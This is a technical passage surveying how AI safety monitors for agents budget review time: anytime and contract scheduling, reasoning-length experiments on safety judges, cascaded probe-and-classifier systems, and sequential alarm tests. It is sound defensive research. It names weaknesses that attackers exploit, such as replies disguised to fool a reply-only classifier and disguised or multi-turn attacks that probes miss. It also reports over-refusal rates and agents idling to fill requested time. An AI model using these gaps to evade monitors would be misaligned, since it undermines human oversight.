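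More processors also lower the factor. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the lowest possible factor with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m. The schedule that achieves this assigns runs to the processors in turn, and each run is (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before. The factor falls from 4 with one processor to about 2.6 with two and 1.9 with four, and it approaches 1 as m grows. For a monitor, running in parallel saves time but uses more tokens.

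A monitor might also forecast when the agent will send its message and shift the doubling schedule so that a run finishes at that moment. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a correct forecast reduces the factor to 2, while the schedule still guarantees 4 if the forecast is wrong. But if the interruption comes even a fraction of a second before the forecast time, the run is unfinished and the factor returns to almost 4.

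Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore study forecasts that give a probability for each possible time. If the probabilities are right, their method finds a schedule with a factor of at most about 2.77 on average, and it again keeps the guarantee of 4. They also prove that, for the hardest distribution of times, performance declines gradually as the forecast gets worse. A rough record of how long agents usually take to reach an irreversible step may therefore be more useful to a monitor than one precise prediction.

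### Checking progress during the run

The methods described so far fix the schedule before the monitor starts. Hansen and Zilberstein recommend a fixed running time when there is little doubt about how fast the answer will improve or how urgently it will be needed. Reviews of agent actions are less predictable, because one script may be three lines long and the next may call twenty others. When there is more doubt, Hansen and Zilberstein let a controller check progress during the run and decide each time whether to continue. The controller needs the probability of reaching each level of quality after a further interval, given the level already reached.

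The controller could use the one-step rule and continue only if the expected gain from the next interval outweighs the harm from the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal when checking whether to continue uses no time or compute, the expected gain from another interval never rises as the answer improves, and the harm from each additional second of delay never falls. The rule can stop too early when progress is slow at first. They cite a method for calculating probabilities whose expected improvement was flat in the near term but substantial later.

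Their solution is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last moment at which the algorithm may run. If q is the present quality, t the time and Δt the next interval, the value of the best policy is

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }

U(q, t) is the utility of stopping now. The sum averages the values of the states that the algorithm may reach if it continues, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm has to stop at the last moment, so the values of the states at that point are known. The values one interval earlier can be calculated from them, and so on back to the start.

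Suppose a monitor is trying to identify the owner of the shared folder. It can take up to three steps, each lasting five seconds and adding 0.5 to the loss. A step has an 80% chance of locating the ownership record. Once the monitor has located the record, each further step has a 60% chance of retrieving the owner's name. If it stops without the name, its best option is to block the action, which has an expected loss of 4.9. Having the name reduces the expected loss to 1. The table gives the expected future loss under the best policy, with the best choice in brackets.

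| Steps left | Record not located | Record located, owner unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 (block) | 4.9 (block) |
| 1 | 4.9 (block) | 3.06 (continue) |
| 2 | 3.93 (continue) | 2.32 (continue) |
| 3 | 3.14 (continue) | – |

The one-step rule would block at the start, because locating the record does not by itself improve the decision. The best policy starts the search and reduces the expected loss from 4.9 to 3.14. If the monitor has not located the record after two steps, it stops searching, because one step is too short to both locate the record and retrieve the name. A developer can compute such a table in advance, like the two thresholds for the ten-second check.

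Assessing progress can also take time, for instance if a second model has to read the first one's notes. Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method so that the policy determines how long to run before the next assessment, or whether to stop without one. In the folder example, assessing progress after the first step is pointless because the monitor should continue whatever the result. An assessment after the second step is worth 0.26, since the monitor can stop early if it already has the name or has made no progress at all. If the time spent on the assessment reduces the expected value by more than that, the monitor should run all three steps without it.

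The method assumes that future progress depends only on the present level of quality. This is doubtful for the folder, since a monitor that has failed twice to find a record probably faces a harder search than one that has just started. The controller must also observe, or at least estimate, the quality of the current answer. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a program looking for the shortest route through a set of cities, which has the length of its best route so far but not the length of the shortest possible one. Similarly, a safety monitor has a current verdict but cannot observe whether it is correct.

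### When several actions wait at once

An operator may use one monitor for many agents, so several actions can be waiting for a verdict at once. Dean and Boddy call dividing time among them deliberation scheduling. When additional time has diminishing returns, the monitor should give each slice of time to the action that would benefit most from it.

Suppose two actions are waiting and the monitor has ten seconds to divide between them. The expected harm from releasing them is 20 for the first and 5 for the second. Both have the simple profile with τ = 5 seconds. The first action should get 8.5 seconds and the second 1.5, which leaves an expected harm of 7.4. Dividing the time equally leaves 9.2, and spending it all on the first action leaves 7.7.

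The order matters when the deadlines differ. Suppose the less dangerous action becomes irreversible after two seconds and the other after ten. A monitor that always worked on the action with the fastest gain would start with the more dangerous one and miss the other's deadline. Dean and Boddy's algorithm avoids this by planning backwards from the last deadline. It assigns the final eight seconds to the more dangerous action, because the other is already irreversible by then, and divides the first two seconds between both. The less dangerous action gets its 1.5 seconds in time, and the expected harm is again 7.4. If another action arrives, the monitor has to compute a new schedule.

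The algorithm also assumes that switching between reviews takes almost no time and that the value of each decision is independent of the others. A language model may have to reread a long transcript each time it returns to an action, which makes small slices of time wasteful. Decisions are not independent for pairs of actions such as reading a private file and then contacting an outside server.

If the reviews are contract algorithms, an interruption can do more harm when several actions await review at once. When a monitor alternates between two actions and may have to give a verdict on either at any moment, the best constant growth rate makes each run 1.5 times as long as the previous one. Compared with a monitor that knew in advance which verdict it would need and when, the worst-case factor is then 6.75, rather than 4 for a single action. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for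 Anytime Problem-Solving* proves the best possible factor for any number of problems and processors.

### What an interruptible safety classifier would need

An interruptible safety classifier needs a usable verdict at every moment, including the first. It also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that among actions it rates 10% likely to be harmful, about 10% are. Without calibration, the monitor cannot weigh releasing an action against blocking it or tell whether deliberating longer is worthwhile. Calibration must hold whenever the classifier is interrupted, so intermediate verdicts need testing as well as final ones. The quality of the verdict must also not fall as time passes.

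That last condition can fail even if the classifier reasons perfectly. Dean and Boddy point out that observations go out of date while a system deliberates. An asynchronous monitor may read a folder's contents, think for a minute and give a verdict on files that the agent has since replaced. A blocking monitor pauses its own agent, but other people and programs may still change the folder.

A single-pass classifier reads the action once and returns a score. It has no verdict until the pass is complete, although that may take only a fraction of a second. Extra time after that doesn't improve the verdict, so the classifier has a one-shot profile. The verdict becomes less accurate only if the situation changes. A developer can calibrate the score against labelled cases, at least for actions like those in the sample. Such a classifier is useful for a first verdict, which a slower monitor can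 later replace. Streaming classifiers, which update their verdict as text arrives, come closer to a true anytime algorithm.

A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict fails the first condition for most of its running time. It resembles a contract algorithm, but often isn't given its time limit in advance. A developer can make it interruptible with the doubling method by requesting a verdict within 250 tokens, then 500, 1,000 and 2,000. If the interruption comes just before the last run finishes, the model has written almost 3,750 tokens and the monitor has the verdict from the 1,000-token run. The loss may be smaller if later runs can reuse earlier results, which the standard theory does not assume. A developer would also have to test whether the theory's assumption that a longer run gives a verdict at least as good holds for a language model.

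The harness could instead cut the text off and ask the model for an immediate verdict. This always produces an answer, but its quality may depend on the order in which the model wrote its argument. Some chains of reasoning list every possible danger and then explain why most do not apply. If the harness cuts one off after the list, the model may block a harmless action. Others begin with the user's innocent purpose and mention the file's real owner only near the end, so a model stopped early may allow a harmful action. The model may also express as much confidence halfway through as it would at the end, so the developer has to calibrate its verdicts separately for each length of reasoning.

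The value of half a chain of reasoning therefore depends on what that half contains. If it has already established that the folder belongs to another team, the monitor can block the action without reading further. A chain that has found nothing so far is harder to interpret. In the simple profile with τ at 5 seconds, a monitor would find 83% of harmful actions within nine seconds, about half its best running time. Finding nothing by then lowers the probability of harm from 2% to about 0.34%, which is below the 0.5% threshold for release in the earlier example. But if the model has spent those nine seconds restating the user's request, the probability is still 2% and releasing the action has an expected loss of 20. Unless a developer has measured how well interrupted chains perform, the safest course is to keep any facts the chain has established and otherwise use the last finished verdict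 or the timeout default.

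## Experiments: does longer deliberation give better decisions?

The worked examples so far assumed that a monitor misses fewer harmful actions the longer it thinks. Experiments with language models support this for some tasks, but only weakly for safety judges, which are models that decide whether a text or an action is harmful. Few studies test a judge at several reasoning lengths. Most only compare a judge that reasons with one that doesn't, and they usually test on chat prompts and replies, not an agent's commands.

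### Safety judges with more and less reasoning

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) varied the length of a judge's reasoning in steps. They had a large model explain, in about 15 sentences on average, why each of a set of chat exchanges was harmful or harmless, and then shorten the explanations to fixed limits between one sentence and ten. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the different lengths and scored them by F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On standard safety tests, a judge that wrote one sentence (about 15 tokens) scored 0.841, the same as one that wrote about 300 tokens. A judge with no reasoning scored 0.832.

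Length mattered more when the rules were new to the judge. On two tests with custom policies, the long-reasoning judge averaged 0.878 and the one-sentence judge 0.854. The whole drop came from CoSA, a test whose policies can contradict the usual ones, for example on slurs in a game. Scores fell from 0.882 to 0.837 on CoSA and stayed at 0.876 on the other test. An operator's own rules about shared folders are probably more like CoSA than like a standard test, so a monitor may need more than one sentence of reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show how well a judge performs when a harness cuts off a long chain of reasoning, because each judge had learned to finish at its own length.

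Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The F1 scores (out of 100) were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had the model write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the model's verdict was usually fixed before it began to write. Such reasoning takes time and cannot change the decision, so its value of computation is negative. Na acknowledges that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters may also be too small to reason well.

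A judge's average accuracy can hide poor performance when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning usually raised accuracy. But with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, an 8-billion-parameter judge caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At its ordinary threshold, the reasoning judge caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

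Suppose those rates held for a thousand agent actions, of which 20 are harmful. At the ordinary threshold, the reasoning judge would catch about 15 of the 20 and wrongly block 150 harmless actions. At the strict threshold, it would wrongly block at most ten but catch only about three harmful actions, while the same judge without reasoning would catch eight. If users will switch off a monitor that interrupts them 150 times, the operator should turn off this judge's reasoning, although catching eight of 20 is a poor result.

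The reasoning judge does worse under the strict threshold because reasoning pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, even when the judge is wrong. Chegini and colleagues traced this by stopping the reasoning after each token and asking for a verdict, much as a harness would when time runs out. For one safe text, the judge's estimated probability that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Across all the wrongly flagged texts, the probability rose steadily as the reasoning went on. Including only texts with a final probability above 50% makes some rise inevitable, but it doesn't explain why the judge ended up almost certain.

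In a related task, checking whether an answer agrees with its source documents, averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of the loss. On one set of questions about COVID-19, again with a 1% limit on false alarms, a 32-billion-parameter model caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average of the two scores. Reasoning lowered the catch rate on some other sets. A monitor that compares a delete command with an ownership record also checks a claim against a document, so it may gain more from reasoning than one that judges chat messages.

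Reasoning can't make up for evidence the judge never receives. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge from screenshots whether an agent has completed its task, not whether it has caused harm. Reasoning added 2.83 percentage points of accuracy for a small model and 0.89 for a much larger one. The length of the agent's run made far more difference, with accuracy falling from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps. The judge saw only the last five screenshots, which weren't enough to confirm that a long task was complete. This is the curve that levels off in the earlier table, and a developer can lower it only by showing the judge more of the run.

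When a model decides for itself whether to refuse a request, reasoning seems to shift its threshold for refusing more than it improves the model's judgement. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found no model that consistently got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too readily. A developer who only wants a stricter or more lenient monitor can adjust the threshold directly, without paying for reasoning tokens.

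### Tasks where more reasoning helps, and where it hurts

Reasoning length matters more when a decision requires calculation. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models trained to make decisions, some of which require much calculation. Penalising reasoning beyond 512 tokens roughly halved its length, but accuracy on the study's paired test questions fell to 52.9%. The developers settled on 3,072 tokens.

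In an experiment with school arithmetic problems, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no difference in accuracy between requested budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. However, the requests had only a weak effect on length. Qwen3-8B, used here to answer questions, produced 433 tokens with a requested budget of 256 and 735 with a requested budget of 1,024, so the result covers a much narrower range of lengths than the requests suggest. Because a model can exceed a budget written into its prompt, a monitor's harness has to enforce the limit.

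More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) locates the point in a model's reasoning where the correct answer first appears, then examines whether further reasoning replaces it with a wrong one. A developer could apply the same method to a monitor's labelled cases to decide when the monitor should stop reasoning.

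The evidence on the newest models comes from agents. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks, including coding, computer use and research, and asked them to work for three different lengths of time on each. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. From the shortest request to the longest, the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks, rose on about a quarter and fell on roughly one in eight. Each agent attempted a task only once at each length, so chance may account for some of those changes. The results are compatible with inverse scaling in current models but can't establish it.

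Extra time did improve results on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. An agent can use the time to get new information, which a model answering a question from memory cannot do. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that, at higher reasoning settings, an agent may spend less of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from information it already has and more on retrieving information, checking results and recovering from errors. A monitor could benefit in the same way if it had permission to open files, but not if it saw only the command.

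### Letting the case determine the budget

If some cases need 15 tokens of reasoning and others need 3,000, a fixed budget wastes time on the first kind and fails on the second. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) trained language models to reason selectively, using a reward based on the value of computation. Huang and colleagues (2025) allocated computation to each question based on accuracy, tokens and elapsed time together. Zhang points out that both methods start from a complete question.

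Zhang proposes to score such systems by on-time quality. If q is the quality of an answer, L its delay and D the longest delay allowed, the score is

J = E[q · 1(L ≤ D)]

The last factor is 1 if the answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one monitor finishes 80% of cases in time and is right in 95% of those, while another finishes every case in time and is right in 85%. The first scores 0.76 and the second 0.85. For a safety monitor, the measure must also account for the timeout default, since a system that fails closed still stops a harmful action when the verdict is late.

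*AdaGuard* (2026) applies the idea to safety judges by training two small models to decide for each policy whether to reason before giving a verdict. One part of the reward discouraged reasoning on examples that a teacher model had found easy. Without it, the judge was reasoning about nearly everything after about 60 training steps. The judge became selective only when reasoning was penalized, as the theory of metareasoning would suggest.

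### Fixing the tolerated error rate in advance

In another approach, the operator first sets β, the tolerated share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this to question-answering models that act on an answer, deliberate further or defer to a human. Once β is set, the procedure has five steps.

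1. Three language models answer a multiple-choice question and state how likely they think each option is. The system averages their probabilities and takes the leading option as its current answer.
2. It describes the state of the debate by two numbers, the leading option's probability and its margin over the runner-up.
3. It looks up the most similar states in past debates with known answers, using the nearest 128, 256 or 512, and calculates how often the leading option was correct.
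4. It lowers that figure to allow for differences between the past cases and the present one, and for the limited size of the sample. The result is a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the answer is right.
5. If the estimate reaches 1 − α, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise the models debate for another round, and if the estimate is still too low after the fourth round, the system defers to a human.

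Wang and colleagues derive the threshold by dividing the tolerated rate β into three parts, β = δ + α + ε. δ is the chance that the lower estimates are wrong, α is the risk that remains when the system acts, and ε allows for what the two numbers leave out about the debate. They set δ to 3% and ε to 2%, so α is β minus 5%. They prove that the share of wrong actions stays below β if new cases resemble past ones and the allowances in step 4 and for ε are large enough. They can test those conditions but can't prove that they hold for a given task.

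| Test | Tolerated wrong actions (β) | Error rate if it always answered after round four | Share of cases acted on | Accuracy when acting | Actual wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| LogiQA | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| MuSR | 76% | 34% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
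| GPQA | 77% | 28% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

Wrong actions stayed below the tolerated rate on all six tests, and on the first four they used only 9–12% of it. This supports the guarantee less than it appears to, because every tolerated rate was higher than the error rate from answering every question. Wang and colleagues, not an operator, chose the rates by searching the training data for one that let the system act as often as possible while keeping wrong actions to at most a tenth of that rate. They say that the rates for GPQA and MuSR are "not a deployable safety setting" and that these rates show there was too little data to justify acting. The other four rates would also be far too high for deletions or payments.

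The sample size sets a lower limit on β. With 512 similar cases, the allowance for sampling error alone is 7.6 percentage points, so the estimate can't exceed 92.4% even if the answer was right in every case. With the 5% reserved for δ and ε, the system could never act if β were below about 13%. To act with β at 1%, the same procedure would need more than 50,000 similar cases with known outcomes. A developer is unlikely to have that many for harmful deletions on a shared volume.

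The method shortened deliberation. On MMLU-Pro it stopped after 2.2 rounds on average, while a version that decided only after the fourth round acted on slightly fewer cases with almost the same accuracy. A simple confidence threshold performed about as well as the full method when tuned to act equally often. The full method's advantage is that the operator can state the rate and the assumptions before deployment, and that it defers when the evidence is weak.

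In the same experiments, longer debate made a clear difference only on the harder test, GPQA. Stopping every debate after the first round gave about 60% accuracy on GPQA, compared with 72% after the fourth. On ARC, the easier test, accuracy was about 96% in both cases.

### Can an agent keep to its own time limit?

An agent that sets its own deliberation budget has to predict how long a task will take, notice how much time has passed and stop when it should. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested all three abilities. They added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for a stated time between about a minute and 60 hours, and timed it from outside. In separate runs, they asked the agent to predict how long it would take and compared the prediction with how long it took without a specified time.

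| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed the request | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Typical factor by which forecasts were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times | 3.8 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times | 2.6 |

Astra kept close to the time requested but was poor at predicting how long its own work would take. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Most of the difference remained when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so it comes mainly from the models.

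An agent can finish on time without having used the time. In 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11, rechecking earlier work, which may be useful, in 24, and sleeping in 14. The time a monitor spends on a review is therefore poor evidence of how careful the review was.

Agents estimated elapsed time much more accurately when the transcript included timestamps and other cues. Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 with these cues and 5.38 without them. A harness can supply the cues with almost no overhead.

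In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a clock and a limit of three quarters of the time they normally needed, and counted late answers as wrong. Qwen3-8B finished only 30% of a set of competition mathematics problems in time. Its reasoning also got only slightly longer when the researchers allowed more time. After they trained it with a reward for finishing on time, it finished 53% within the limit, but its accuracy rose only from 27% to 33%. Reinforcement learning without a time limit raised the share finished on time only to 33%.

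Their reward would suit a blocking monitor poorly. Among correct answers that arrive in time, the reward is higher for those that use more of the allowance, so a monitor trained on it would learn to keep the agent waiting. A reward based on the value of computation would instead subtract a penalty for the delay.

Ma and colleagues also found that the best way to use a fixed amount of time depends on how fast the tools respond. In one text game with no tool delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because it could take more turns. When each tool call took about 50 seconds, all the models had a similar number of turns and the 32-billion-parameter model did best. If a monitor's lookups are fast, a smaller model that checks more files may therefore be a better choice than a larger one that has time to check only a few.

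These results support having the harness set and enforce the budget, while letting the agent or monitor finish early. An agent can suggest a figure, but the harness should correct it using past runs. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, and some of that error is consistent enough to remove. An asynchronous monitor should be equally careful with an agent's estimate of when it will reach an irreversible step. If the agent estimates ten minutes and is off by a factor of three, the step could come in just over three minutes, so the monitor needs a usable verdict by then.

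## Experiments: cheap checks first, and classifiers that judge as they read

A monitor can get an early verdict from a check that uses little compute and save slower reasoning for the actions that need it. In a cascade, the first check runs on every action, and a second check that uses more compute runs only on the actions the first one escalates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published tests of cascades in January 2026. Other researchers have tested classifiers that revise their verdict while a model is still writing or an agent is still working.

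### What two stages cost and what they miss

Let c1 be the cost of the first stage per action, c2 the cost of the second, and q the share of actions that the first stage passes on. The expected cost per action is

c1 + q·c2

The cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on every action if q is below 1 − c1/c2. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of actions, the cascade uses 0.43c2. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so passing on fewer actions would save little. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the total is about q·c2, and halving q halves the total.

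The same formula gives the average delay if c1 and c2 are in seconds, but actions that reach the second stage wait for both stages. If the first stage takes 0.2 seconds, the second takes 10 seconds and q is 10%, the average delay is 1.2 seconds, but one action in ten waits 10.2 seconds.

A two-stage cascade blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so it wrongly blocks fewer harmless actions than the second stage would alone, but misses more harmful ones. Suppose that 20 of every thousand actions are harmful. The first stage flags 95% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones, so it passes 19 harmful and 98 harmless actions to the second stage. If the second stage reviewed all thousand, it would catch 18 harmful actions and wrongly block about ten harmless ones. If the two stages make independent errors, the cascade catches about 17 and wrongly blocks about one. It also runs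 the second stage, which takes more compute, on only 117 actions instead of a thousand.

That extra miss is the harmful action the first stage cleared, so even a perfect second stage would catch only 19 of the 20. The developer can raise q by lowering the first stage's threshold so that it clears fewer harmful actions. A low threshold is acceptable because a false flag at the first stage leads only to a second check.

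A cascade can instead send the second stage only the cases where the first stage is uncertain. The ten-second check in the theory section shows where the limits might lie. When a harmful action would cause a loss of 1,000, that check was worth running only if the probability of harm was between about 0.14% and 3.6%. A first stage with calibrated probabilities should therefore release actions below that range, block those above it and send the rest to the second stage. The second stage then doesn't have to review obvious attacks, but it can't correct the first stage's confident false blocks any more than it can correct confident misses.

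Sending a small random sample of the cleared actions to the second stage catches few of the first stage's misses but lets the developer estimate how many there are. In the example, the first stage clears 883 of every thousand actions, one of them harmful. A 1% sample of the cleared actions adds about nine second-stage reviews per thousand actions and catches about one miss in a hundred. Over a million actions, the sample would contain about ten harmful actions, and the second stage would flag nine of them. It would also flag about 88 harmless ones, so someone would have to sort through nearly a hundred cases to estimate the first stage's miss rate.

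### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two classifiers without a cascade. One read the user's request and the other read the model's reply, both to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. Attackers could also get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which had not read the request.

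The newer work starts with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the request. This used 50% more compute than the older design, so the researchers added a smaller language model to check each exchange first. They then replaced the smaller model with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

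| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In the cascade with a small model, c1 is about a third of c2 and q is about 10%, as in the first example. Part of the cascade's compute saving came from other engineering improvements, since the newer second-stage classifier alone used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier.

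With a probe, c1 is almost zero because the probe reads activity that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the formula gives 0.055c2, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43c2. The reported reduction was also about eightfold. If the older design in the table had the same 23% overhead as the 2025 system, the new one would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

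When the probe passes an exchange on, the system bases its final verdict on both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the second classifier. On past attacks, combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, and the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the text classifier's. This fits the lesson from Wald's test that repeated checks help most when they draw on different evidence. Using the probe alone would have been worse, partly because it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

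The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The probe cascade also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system classified real traffic without acting on the results.

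The evidence that the probe cascade is harder to defeat is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and at the older design's rate they would have found 3.7 on average. If weaknesses turned up independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The difference between the probe cascade and the cascade that used a small model could easily be chance. The evidence that the probe cascade saves computation is much stronger.

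### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe first scores each prompt using the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes it. The system allows the prompt if the score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Scores between the two are treated as uncertain, and a language model reads the prompt and decides.

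The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash alone. Because the probe costs almost nothing, this corresponds to passing on about 2% of prompts. Passing on more than the best share of prompts raised the error, so a developer can't assume that using the stronger model more is safer. However, the error bars overlap at most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

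The two classifiers had different weaknesses, as the table shows for the probe that the researchers selected and for Flash.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
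| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

If the probe confidently clears a disguised attack, the attack never reaches Flash, so Flash can correct only the misses where the probe's score was uncertain.

The researchers minimised an overall error that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses. That suits a service with millions of harmless users and very few attackers. In the ten-second example, where 2% of actions are harmful and each one released causes a loss of 1,000, an extra percentage point on the miss rate adds about four times as much expected loss as an extra point on the false-block rate. A monitor for destructive commands would therefore need different thresholds, even with the same probe.

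Long inputs are especially difficult for probes, which matters because agent transcripts can be very long. A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changed the average. The selected probe uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, which reduced misses to 3% without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

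### Harmful requests and honest mistakes

Both cascades screen for people who want forbidden help, so their results may not carry over to an agent's own errors. A request for help with a weapon usually contains some sign of its purpose, even if the user disguises it. But a command that deletes another team's folder may be identical to one that deletes the user's own test data. If the agent mistakes the folder for test data, its internal activity may not reveal the error either.

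A low score from a probe would then end the review before anybody looked up the owner. A developer could instead have the first stage pass on every deletion on a shared volume, whatever the score. This raises q, but only for a kind of action that agents take less often than reading or editing files. The developer would also need to measure both error rates again, because neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's test set consists of well-meant commands with harmful results.

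### Judging while the text arrives

A streaming classifier updates its classification as text or actions arrive and can stop them midway. Anthropic's exchange classifier updates after each batch of tokens, and its probe updates after every token. Training such a classifier is difficult because each label, harmful or harmless, applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's harm score towards 50%.

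Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to errors at the tokens where the probe's harm scores are highest. Low scores during the harmless opening of a harmful exchange add almost nothing to the training loss, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't stop a reply.

Frequent checking creates more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor checks an agent after each of 40 steps, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about a third of harmless runs. The developer therefore has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for the whole run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier tests on four sets of agent tasks in which monitors could rank runs well and still fail to give a usable first alert at a low false-alarm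 rate.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, test the whole history of scores. Another model, called a verifier, scores the run after each step. If S1 to St are the scores so far, the test calculates

M_t = p0(S1, …, St) / p1(S1, …, St)

Here p0 is the probability density of that history among runs that fail, and p1 is its density among runs that succeed. The monitor raises an alarm when M_t exceeds a threshold. This is Wald's likelihood ratio test, except that it doesn't assume independent observations and has no lower threshold for accepting a run early. If both densities were known, a threshold of 1/α would ensure that at most a share α of successful runs ever triggered an alarm, however long they lasted. For α = 1%, an alarm would require a history more than 100 times as likely among failures as among successes.

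In practice, the developer has to estimate the densities from past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues use a separate sample to set the threshold. They record the highest value that M_t reached in each successful run, then choose a threshold high enough to allow for the sample's limited size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate on new runs is at most α, provided that they come from the same distribution as the old ones. The sample must contain at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, which is 299 for α = 1% and δ = 5%. A busy operator could collect that many quickly.

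The guarantee limits false alarms, but a safety monitor usually has more need of a limit on misses. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the developer can swap the two hypotheses to control misses instead. The 299 runs would then have to be failures, and few developers have that many labelled examples of an agent destroying shared files. The experiments also measured whether the agent's final answer was correct, not whether its actions were safe. On one of six datasets, stopping doubtful runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

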